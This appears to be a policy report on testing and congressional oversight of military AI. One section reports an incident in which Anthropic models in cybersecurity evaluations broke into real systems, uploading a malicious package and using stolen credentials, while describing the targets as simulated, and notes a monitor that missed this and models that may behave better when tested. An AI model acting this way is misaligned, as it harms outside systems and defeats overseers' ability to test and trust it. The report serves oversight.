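Frequent model updates increase the amount of testing needed. If the department approved 20 uses and wanted 299 trials of each, every new model would need 5,980 trials, which would be hard to finish within the department's 30-day target for adopting it.

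Battle plans are also harder to score than image recognition. Whether a picture contains a launcher has a definite answer, but only an experienced officer can judge a battle plan, and two officers may disagree. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns. Because the errors are plausible, a hurried grader could miss them, just as a hurried commander would.

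Little official procedure exists for testing generative AI, because the AI testing manual excludes it. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), last year's defense authorization act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year. A powerful model used by a small targeting cell could therefore be left out of those assessments, although its mistakes might matter more than those of a popular writing assistant.

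The most awkward problem, which Anthropic warns about, is that models may recognize an evaluation and behave better during it. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the good behavior more precisely.

### Anthropic's faulty test environment

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real computers while their written reasoning often described the targets as simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and a longer assessment in September added a fourth.

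The exercises were a standard type called capture the flag, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment built by an outside company had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

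In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

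In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also at fault, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. Military investigators could make the same mistake if they accepted a chat assistant's explanation of its own error.

A network check before each run would probably have prevented the harm, but it wouldn't have revealed the behavior. Anthropic's tests before release missed this behavior because none of them combined conflicting evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case too. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only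 the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

Anthropic had also seen a small warning earlier. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. That version did slightly worse on tests of good behavior, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. A real decline can look like normal variation when a test has too few trials. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it, which the company now considers a mistake.

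When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. It is hard to know what this means for real operations, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where its products have safeguards that these tests left out.

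Soldiers often train on the same screens they use in war, so a model that has mostly seen exercises might treat a real crisis as another exercise. Testers should therefore vary the cues that suggest a situation is real and check whether the model's behavior changes.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

Human approval of an AI system's recommendations adds safety only if the person approving them notices the bad ones. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

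People can trust a machine's advice too much, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that deserves trust, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

In May 2025, the same researchers measured both errors in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

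1. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five pictures.
2. They then judged ten more pictures under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds, with parts of the aircraft obscured.
3. After most answers, they received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice would be right.
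4. They could then keep or change their answer.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. Counting trials in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the public.

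This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, and military training might be part of the reason. But during practice, the comparison group was right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 percent. Following advice is sensible for someone who is guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not remove the effect of such a large difference.

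The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the person's first answer already agreed with it. The study also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and these errors matter in missile warning.

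The results may not carry over to a working command post. About half the AI advice was wrong, and people are likely to be more careful with such advice than with advice that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves, its remaining errors could therefore become harder to catch.

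If a tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, testers need about 10,000 ordinary trials to watch operators handle 100 errors. They need far fewer if they plant errors among mostly correct recommendations and count how many the operators miss. The operators should come from the units that will use the tool and work at wartime speed under their unit's real procedures. If those procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies, better training won't solve the problem.

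### What the Air Force published about its AI planning tools

The Air Force has released findings from a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI tools help crews plan attacks. The experiments used prototypes and were not formal operational tests, but the findings show how much an outsider can learn from an official announcement.

In the second round, held in mid-2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour.

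Those solutions covered only about 20 problems, so for judging reliability the sample is closer to 20 than to 6,000. If a tool ignores cloud, it will probably make the same mistake in every solution to a cloudy problem. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part, gave an example of this kind of error, in which a tool recommended an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He also put the comparison at ten options to three, far short of 30 times, though the two accounts may be counting different things.

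The department also said one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That is a prediction made after the developers had seen the answers. A fair test would be to make the change and then run the tool on new problems.

The third round, whose results appeared in January 2026, asked for complete plans of action and involved American, Canadian and British operators. In an official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable and that the tools took less than a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one tool made fewer errors than the humans.

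The gain in speed is probably real because it is so large. The quality figures are harder to interpret, because the account compares the best tools with typical human performance and doesn't say how many plans were scored. If 32 of 33 plans were viable, the true rate could be as low as 86 percent, whereas if 291 of 300 were, it would be at least about 95 percent. The human score also needs an explanation. If trained crews produce unworkable plans half the time, the Air Force has a serious problem unrelated to AI, and if they don't, the exercise may have been unrealistic.

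The account says that the team observed no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output, but it doesn't say how many outputs they checked. Even if they checked 100 independent outputs and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

Weather is the most worrying gap. It had caused trouble in the second round, but the third didn't fully include it because the simulation couldn't handle it properly. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The published results therefore don't show whether the tools have stopped choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days. They also don't show how often operators caught unviable plans, although the Air Force presents the human's final decision as the safeguard.

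### Questions for a hearing

Members should send these questions to the witness a week ahead and request the master plan, data and model cards, test reports and monitoring plan at the same time. Some answers may have to wait for a closed session. The testing office has lost staff, and Legis1 describes concerns there about weapons reaching troops with unresolved problems, so members shouldn't assume someone else has already asked these questions.

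1. What exact task did you test, and in which expected conditions have you not tested it?
2. What result would have counted as a failure? Who decided that, and on what date?
3. How many trials did you run, and how many failed? What failure rate can you rule out with 95 percent confidence?
4. How many different flights, sites or scenarios did those trials come from?
5. Had the developers seen any of the test data?
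6. In which condition did the system do worst, and how badly did it do?
7. Is the version now in use the one you tested? If not, which tests did you repeat?
8. When you gave operators advice you knew to be wrong, how often did they follow it? How often did they reject good advice?
9. Were the operators from ordinary units, and did they work at the speed you expect in war?
10. Who tried to attack the system, and what did you forbid them to touch?
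11. Who confirmed that the test environment had no connection to real networks?
12. If this is a language model, which uses have you approved, and what stops people from using it for anything else?
13. Does the model behave the same way when nothing suggests that it is in a test? How do you know?
14. Who checks the system's performance in the field, and can that person switch it off?
15. Did any tester object to fielding the system or attach conditions, and may the committee see what they wrote?

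## Getting evidence from outside the program office

Most of the documents an overseer would request about the launcher-finding software come from the program office or its military service. The program office knows the software best, but it also has to deliver on time, and it can produce a misleading result without lying. Suppose the software fails 12 of 100 trials. The manager discards six failures because someone set up the camera incorrectly, and four more because engineers have since fixed the bug that caused them. The briefing slide now shows two failures in 90 trials, or about 2 percent instead of 12. Each exclusion might be reasonable, but someone with no stake in the delivery date should decide whether it is.

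The more independent a source is from a program, the less access it usually has to the program's data. Reporters, for example, have no stake in the program but rarely see the raw data, while the service's operational test agency has the data but answers to the service leaders who want the software. Overseers therefore need people who have a legal right to the data and whose careers don't depend on the program's success.

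### Why Congress created the testing office

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers acted after M16 rifles malfunctioned in the Vietnam War and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, failed its tests.

The law is meant to protect the office's director from pressure. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 139*, the president appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can fire the director but must give both chambers the reasons. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, the director's powers include access to test plans and data, direct communication with the secretary, and independence from other acquisition officials.

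The largest weapons programs can't move beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until they complete initial operational testing, according to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 4171*. The provision doesn't require them to do well in the tests, so a weapon can perform badly and still enter full production if officials accept the risk. The office's reports matter because they show bad results to people who can refuse funding.

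Most AI tools are too small for that production rule, so independent scrutiny of them depends largely on the oversight list. DOT&E gives three criteria for listing a program: high cost, a critical warfighting capability, or high interest from Congress or the department. Because congressional interest counts, a chairman who wants independent evidence on the launcher-finding software can write to the director, state the committee's interest and ask for a listing. The director could refuse, but the committee could use a written refusal at the next hearing.

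The Senate has lately had little say in who runs the office. Raymond O'Toole was acting director from January 2025. That May, Hegseth gave the duties to Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Quade was still "performing the duties" of director when he signed the annual report in March 2026. An acting director can do honest work, but has not had to promise independence at a confirmation hearing.

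### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also put the office's senior executives on leave, ended contractor support within seven days and set a new staff of 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Military Times adds one senior leader, for a total of 46, but the order seems to count that leader among the 30 civilians, for a total of 45.

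| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the office, including military | 94 | 45 or 46 | about −50% |
| Civilians in the office | 82 | 30 or 31 | about −63% |
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | −76% |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | −35% |

Published percentages for the staff cut differ because they are based on different counts. The office had 94 people working in it and 126 civilian positions it could fill, some of which were probably vacant. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren puts the staff cut at about 74 percent and the accompanying budget cut at almost 80 percent.

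Hegseth said in a video that the change would help "warfighters get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he also expected it to save $300 million a year. That is about $6 million for each person removed, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other activities instead of salaries. The Pentagon later told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review behind the order.

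One reasonable argument for a smaller office is that each service already has its own testers, and a second layer can repeat their work. The office also stayed productive. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* lists 43 reports and 87 approved test plans for fiscal 2025, compared with 47 reports and 65 plans the year before. But only the last four months of fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, came after the order. Approving more plans with fewer people may also mean that each plan got less attention.

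The office still reported bad news in fiscal 2025, when it judged only 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. It is therefore weak evidence that weapons are getting worse, but it does suggest that the office was not passing everything.

Critics reply that the work was never redundant. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that 99 programs lost oversight. The losses include operational testing of the Army's new rifle, and failures in that kind of weapon had helped lead to the office's creation. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that the departing contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. The group doubts that the office can still oversee every major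 program, as the law requires.

Coverage fell less than the shorter list suggests. DOT&E says it merged some entries and kept some programs under live-fire oversight while dropping them from operational testing. Even so, the number of programs per civilian in the office rose from about three to almost six.

The best evidence on the effects comes from GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*. GAO interviewed action officers, the staff who each follow particular programs, and they said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. For about two months, the end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed for the office. The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programs harder to oversee, and its senior deputy directors, whose rank had put them on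 more equal terms with the military leaders of weapons programs.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its interviews are good evidence of lost capacity, though action officers would benefit from a larger staff. GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such cases would be hard to find because the officers worry mainly about faults that nobody documents.

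Coverage is thinnest among programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 of these programs by February 2026. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. The route naturally suits AI projects on tight schedules. DOT&E wrote in its annual report that testing AI requires more people who understand software integration and data analysis.

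### How Congress responded

Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the secretary to request "sufficient" money for the director to carry out the office's duties. It also calls for resources to pay outside research centers for support. The next budget request would still cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. What counts as sufficient is a matter of opinion, so the secretary can argue that a third of the money is enough for a smaller mission.

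Staff tracking AI policy could easily miss section 904. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act has a subtitle devoted to AI, but section 904 is elsewhere in the law.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a new dispute that began in the summer of 2026, when the office took its annual reports off its website. All the unclassified reports were gone by 31 July. Current law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or restricted. The sentence Warren's letter quotes from the statute guarantees Congress a copy but does not mention the public or a website.

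Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions on 12 August and asked for answers within two weeks. They asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to remove from the oversight list. They also asked how the office would measure its performance if automation and AI took over some staff duties. Both are ranking members, the senior minority members of their subcommittees, so neither can issue a subpoena alone. On 31 August, five days after the deadline, Terrill described lawmakers as demanding answers.

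The final fiscal 2027 bill deals with several of these problems. Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The earlier House version, listed by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, had a section on only the deputies, so negotiators seem to have added the annual reports later. Senior deputies would restore some of the office's standing, but they can't replace the action officers who read the test data.

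Section 217 concerns a test data repository and regional test hubs under the department's Test Resource Management Center. GAO had suggested that Congress consider whether the department needed its own repository instead of relying on one run by a contractor. A repository will help only if the testing office can access it without the program manager's permission.

Section 218 concerns an alternative testing pathway for designated programs, which also appears in the Bill Sponsor listing of the Senate's version. The pathway could bring testers in earlier or become another way to skip tests. Committee staff should check who designates the programs and whether the director keeps full access to the data. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programs.

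The bill's text is dated 8 December 2026, and none of these sections binds the department until the bill becomes law.

### What other watchdogs can provide

GAO works for Congress, so the department can't shrink it by memorandum. A committee can also start a GAO review with report language, which is how the audit of the testing office began. But GAO can't force the department to act. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of the 13 recommendations on test policy in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

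GAO audits are also slow compared with AI development. GAO first briefed the committees on the testing office in May 2026, a year after the cuts. A six-month audit of one model might describe a version that the department replaced several updates ago. GAO is better suited to auditing the testing process. For example, it could select 30 of the department's AI tools at random and check whether each has a test report for the version in use. If all 30 did, GAO could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 10 percent of the department's tools lacked one.

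The department's inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The office can investigate a tester's complaint that a manager changed a result, which a congressional committee would struggle to do from outside. The secretary can block certain inquiries to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons. For AI, the inspector general would be most useful in checking whether managers followed the testing manual and whether the records behind a fielding decision are genuine.

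In recent defense authorization acts, Congress has also required the department to report changes to Directive 3000.09, approvals of autonomous weapons and waivers of the senior review. These reports address the secrecy that Human Rights Watch complained about in 2023, but they leave gaps. A memorandum from the secretary could change practice without changing the directive's text. Reports on approvals also leave out exempt weapons, so members would still need the exemption records. Members would also need test results to know how an approved weapon performed.

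| Evidence | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office's annual report | Test results, and shortages of staff who can test AI | Published in March 2026; off the website by 31 July |
| Testing office's report on AI survivability | Testing whether AI systems can survive attack | Completed for the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| GAO review of test policy | 13 recommendations | Public; none addressed by August 2026 |
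| GAO audit of the testing office | Effects of the 2025 cuts | Public |
| Department's analysis of the cuts | Their effect on the office's work | Required by Congress; still missing in May 2026 |
| Testing office's workforce study | Whether staff can handle the workload | Under way in June 2026 |
| Reports on Directive 3000.09 | Policy changes, approvals and waivers | Owed to Congress, not automatically to the public |

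### Investigating the school strike in Minab

During the 2026 war with Iran, a deadly strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In a report on the 16 September congressional hearing, Oliverio linked the hearing's discussion of AI-enabled decisions to March coverage of the strike. That link is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that the school was selected using software. As Clark said, the military used AI tools to plan strikes in that war, but a strike can go wrong for reasons unrelated to those tools.

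An investigator would begin with several possible causes and look for records that could tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Record that would support it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Old or wrong intelligence | A file that listed the building as military before any AI tool used it | Intelligence agencies |
| AI misidentification | Logs in which the tool marked the building as a target despite correct data | The targeting unit and the contractor |
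| Poor human checking | An approval record that shows a very short review or an ignored warning | The command that approved the strike |
| Weapon error | An intended aim point somewhere else | The unit that fired |
| Another force's weapon | Fragments or flight data that match no American weapon | Intelligence agencies |

More than one of these could be true, and AI could also contribute without misidentifying anything. Suppose ten analysts each have eight hours to check targets. If software lengthens the list from 100 targets to 1,000 and nobody adds analysts, the time available for each target falls from 48 minutes to less than five. The analysts may then miss an old database error that they would otherwise have caught, and the software's logs would still look normal.

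Investigators could test whether AI made a difference by first running the same version of the tool on the same data. They could then give the file to analysts who don't have the tool, mixed in with other cases so that the analysts don't know which one went wrong. If the analysts also choose the school, the file probably caused the error.

Members of Congress can't run that experiment, but they can ask questions that are hard to evade:

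- Did an AI tool nominate this target, rank it, or match a weapon to it?
- Which version was in use, and had anyone tested it on protected sites such as schools and hospitals?
- When did a person last confirm what the building was?
- How many targets did each analyst check that day?
- Has the department preserved the logs, the data and the model?

The department could probably answer the first question in public with a yes or a no. Discussing imagery and intelligence sources would require a closed session, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would both have a claim to that information. The request to preserve records is the most urgent because the strike was in the news by 24 March, and a tool with monthly updates would have changed at least five times before the September hearing.

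A finding that AI played no part would be just as valuable, because without it Congress might write new rules for software when the real problem was an out-of-date file.

### Common failures and their remedies

Required reports often arrive late or not at all. GAO found that at least three of the 28 defense organizations facing workforce cuts in the fiscal 2026 budget request never gave Congress the explanation it had required, as reported by Defense One (2026). One was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Officials said the department had not given them guidance on how to proceed. A law that requires a report should name the person who must sign it, list its minimum contents and set a due date.

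If the report still doesn't come, Congress can restrict funding. According to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel limits inconvenience officials without delaying equipment for troops. Congress also sees some value in persistence. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledges a "modest improvement" in how promptly the executive branch sends budget details, then adds further reporting requirements.

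Classification is a harder problem because much of it is justified. An enemy who knew that the launcher-finding software failed at night would move launchers at night. But the number of waivers, the date of the last test and the name of the official who approved a system usually reveal much less. The testing office has to provide an unclassified version of its annual report with any classified one, and Congress could extend that rule to reports on autonomous weapons. Committees also need enough cleared staff to read the classified versions.

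Few of those staff have worked as software testers. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and each new reporting requirement gives the same small group more to read. A committee can borrow specialists from GAO or hire a former tester for the months when it writes the authorization act. It can also demand results in a standard form, with the number of trials, failures and untested conditions on the first page, so that a generalist can spot a gap.

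Hearings usually come after something has gone wrong. They can still be useful, as the Senate's 1980 inquiry into false missile warnings was, but by then the department has bought the system and units depend on it. Members have more influence if they get the test report before the fielding decision. For urgent wartime systems, a short notice within days of fielding, followed by the full results, would be more realistic. Instead of waiting for a strike that makes the news, committees could also ask for regular data on near misses, which the incident repository in the Senate committee's bill would collect.

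## Writing testing and human oversight rules into law

Federal law already contains some rules on testing military AI, but most require the department to set up a process and let its officials set the standard. The main rules are in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

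Section 1533 requires the department to produce a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess major systems by January 2028. Neither deadline has passed, but committees shouldn't wait for the framework's, because a framework that Congress first sees in June 2027 will be hard to change before officials start using it.

Section 1534 concerns digital sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can try AI without affecting live systems. Anthropic's accident with an open internet connection shows why someone should check the isolation before each test. A sandbox also reveals little about how a tool performs with tired operators or in bad weather, so it can't replace operational testing.

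Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the department for advanced AI, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. They must produce a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist today. DefenseScoop (2025) lists the services' vice chiefs, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer among the members. The list doesn't include the director of the testing office, although the secretary can add other officials. It is unclear whether the committee has started work, but congressional staff could find out by requesting its minutes.

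The act is stricter about where AI comes from. Section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress has been much slower to restrict how the department uses American AI.

### Whether companies or Congress should set the limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the department in February and March 2026 drew attention to that gap. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department replied that its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance and letting AI decide on its own to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. Anthropic worried that the guidelines had loopholes. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk and ended its contract, and federal agencies were told to cut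 ties with it. Anthropic sued over the label.

Anthropic had reason to worry about autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 permits them, so the department was claiming a stronger rule than the one it had written. According to a report carried by Newswav, department spokesman Sean Parnell also said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", but the next secretary could take a different view.

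A company has good reasons to set limits. It knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and it can add a contract term in weeks, while Congress usually needs a year. But a contract restricts only one supplier, so if Anthropic refuses to let its model run an autonomous weapon, the department can buy from a competitor that agrees. A company also can't see most of what happens on classified networks, and nobody elected it to make military policy.

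The department's demand for "any lawful use" makes legislation more important, because it leaves only the law to limit how a model is used. Slotkin, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told department nominees at a hearing that "we have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", and blamed Congress for this. Two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, presented their own bill as a response to the department's treatment of companies that insisted on safeguards (Office of Senator Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

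Congress is better placed than companies to set the minimum rules, because a statute binds every supplier and the department's own programmers. Companies could still warn about a model's faults and refuse work they think unsafe. It is harder to say whether Congress can write rules precise enough to be effective.

### The competing Senate bills

Slotkin introduced the first of four main U.S. Senate bills, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), on 17 March. The other three followed within a few days of each other in June. Mark Kelly wrote the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Adam Schiff proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), and Coons and Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists as S. 4707.

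| | Slotkin | Kelly and Subramanyam | Schiff | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and date | S. 4113, 17 March | S. 4682, 4 June | S. 4697, 8 June | S. 4707, 8 June |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | "Ultimate human responsibility", with a definition | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", sorted into two risk levels |
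| Who approves fielding | The officials named in the 2023 directive | Director of the testing office | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, jointly | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
| Testing | Results required for a waiver | Simulated attacks before fielding, new tests after significant updates | Developmental and operational tests, plus cyber tests every quarter | Twelve criteria for the testing office to enforce |
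| Waiver | Secretary only, for a year at a time | None, but design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" | None | Under secretary can waive an updated legal review |
| What Congress receives | Notice of each waiver within five days | Reports and briefings every six months | Reports every six months, naming noncompliant systems | Annual report until 2037 |

The Slotkin, Schiff and Coons-Reed bills would also restrict the use of AI in nuclear launches and in domestic surveillance. Kelly's bill addresses neither.

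A fifth bill, from Kirsten Gillibrand, deals mainly with high-risk uses, including nuclear ones. In July, Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which sets yet another standard, "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bills can be weaker than their publicity suggests. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a ban on autonomous weapons that kill "without human authorization". The bill requires only "appropriate" human judgment and supervision, so a commander who switches on a drone and lets it hunt for tanks might satisfy it. In a Responsible Statecraft article on Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills, a critic named González called it misleading to suggest that the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use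 of AI.

Slotkin's waiver contains the only numerical test in the four bills. To get a waiver, the secretary must certify that the weapon is no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained humans doing the same job in the same conditions. If those humans act against that intent in 2 percent of cases, testers would need about 149 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the machine does no worse. The bill doesn't specify a confidence level, so the secretary could try to certify the weapon after fewer trials.

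This standard sets a low bar for machines where humans perform poorly. A machine that failed half the time would roughly match the human teams in the Air Force's planning experiment. The standard also counts errors without considering how they spread. A software fault could repeat the same misjudgment in every copy of a weapon, while one tired operator misjudges only a few targets.

Schiff's bill is the strictest. Within about a year of enactment, the secretary would have to review every covered weapon in use and immediately stop using any that didn't comply. This would give the department a strong reason to comply, but a missing training document could force it to stop using a weapon that works well. The bill also defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a four-star general who has never seen the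 engagement in question and couldn't plausibly exercise the "ultimate discretion" the bill calls for.

### How the Senate committee's rules would work

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its main AI rules in sections 1647 and 1653 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) called them the committee's first attempt at such regulation. The Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text, the starting draft that the committee then amends. Slotkin had predicted that the base text would also include her own language, and told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that inclusion signals bipartisan agreement.

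According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's language largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and takes substantial portions from Kelly's. Those two bills show how most of the rules would work, although the committee may have changed details, especially the waivers.

**Human judgment.** The committee would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without it. The Coons-Reed bill tries to make this phrase more specific by sorting weapons into two levels by risk (Office of Senator Coons, *RAIDA One Pager*, 2026). A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, while a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk.

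Sorting weapons by danger is sensible, but the bill never specifies how much human judgment either level requires. An inspector could confirm that a drone is at Level 2 and still not know whether its operator must approve each shot. AI software is placed in Level 2 if its failure would severely affect its mission or if it uses legally protected personal or health data. A program that schedules medical appointments could therefore be at the same level as one that recommends targets.

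Kelly's phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is more useful because his bill defines it through abilities that testers can observe. A commander or operator must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon works, supervise and stop it, and keep its use within the law. Testers could time how long operators take to stop a weapon that is about to attack the wrong vehicle. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly got the provision into the committee's bill.

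**Means to intervene.** The committee's rules call for ways to supervise a weapon and end an attack. In Kelly's original, these duties apply "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio link and then argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. If the committee kept this qualifier, Congress should at least require a named official to explain in writing why a design prevents the operator from intervening.

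**Fail-safes.** Kelly's bill requires mechanisms for manual control when an enemy jams or deceives a weapon, but jamming often cuts the radio link that manual control depends on. Schiff's bill has a more practical rule for drones. If a drone loses its link, it may attack only targets a human has already selected. Commanders would dislike this, since working through jamming is one of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous. Congress would have to choose between requiring humans to select the targets and letting jammed drones select their own, a choice that the term "fail-safe" obscures.

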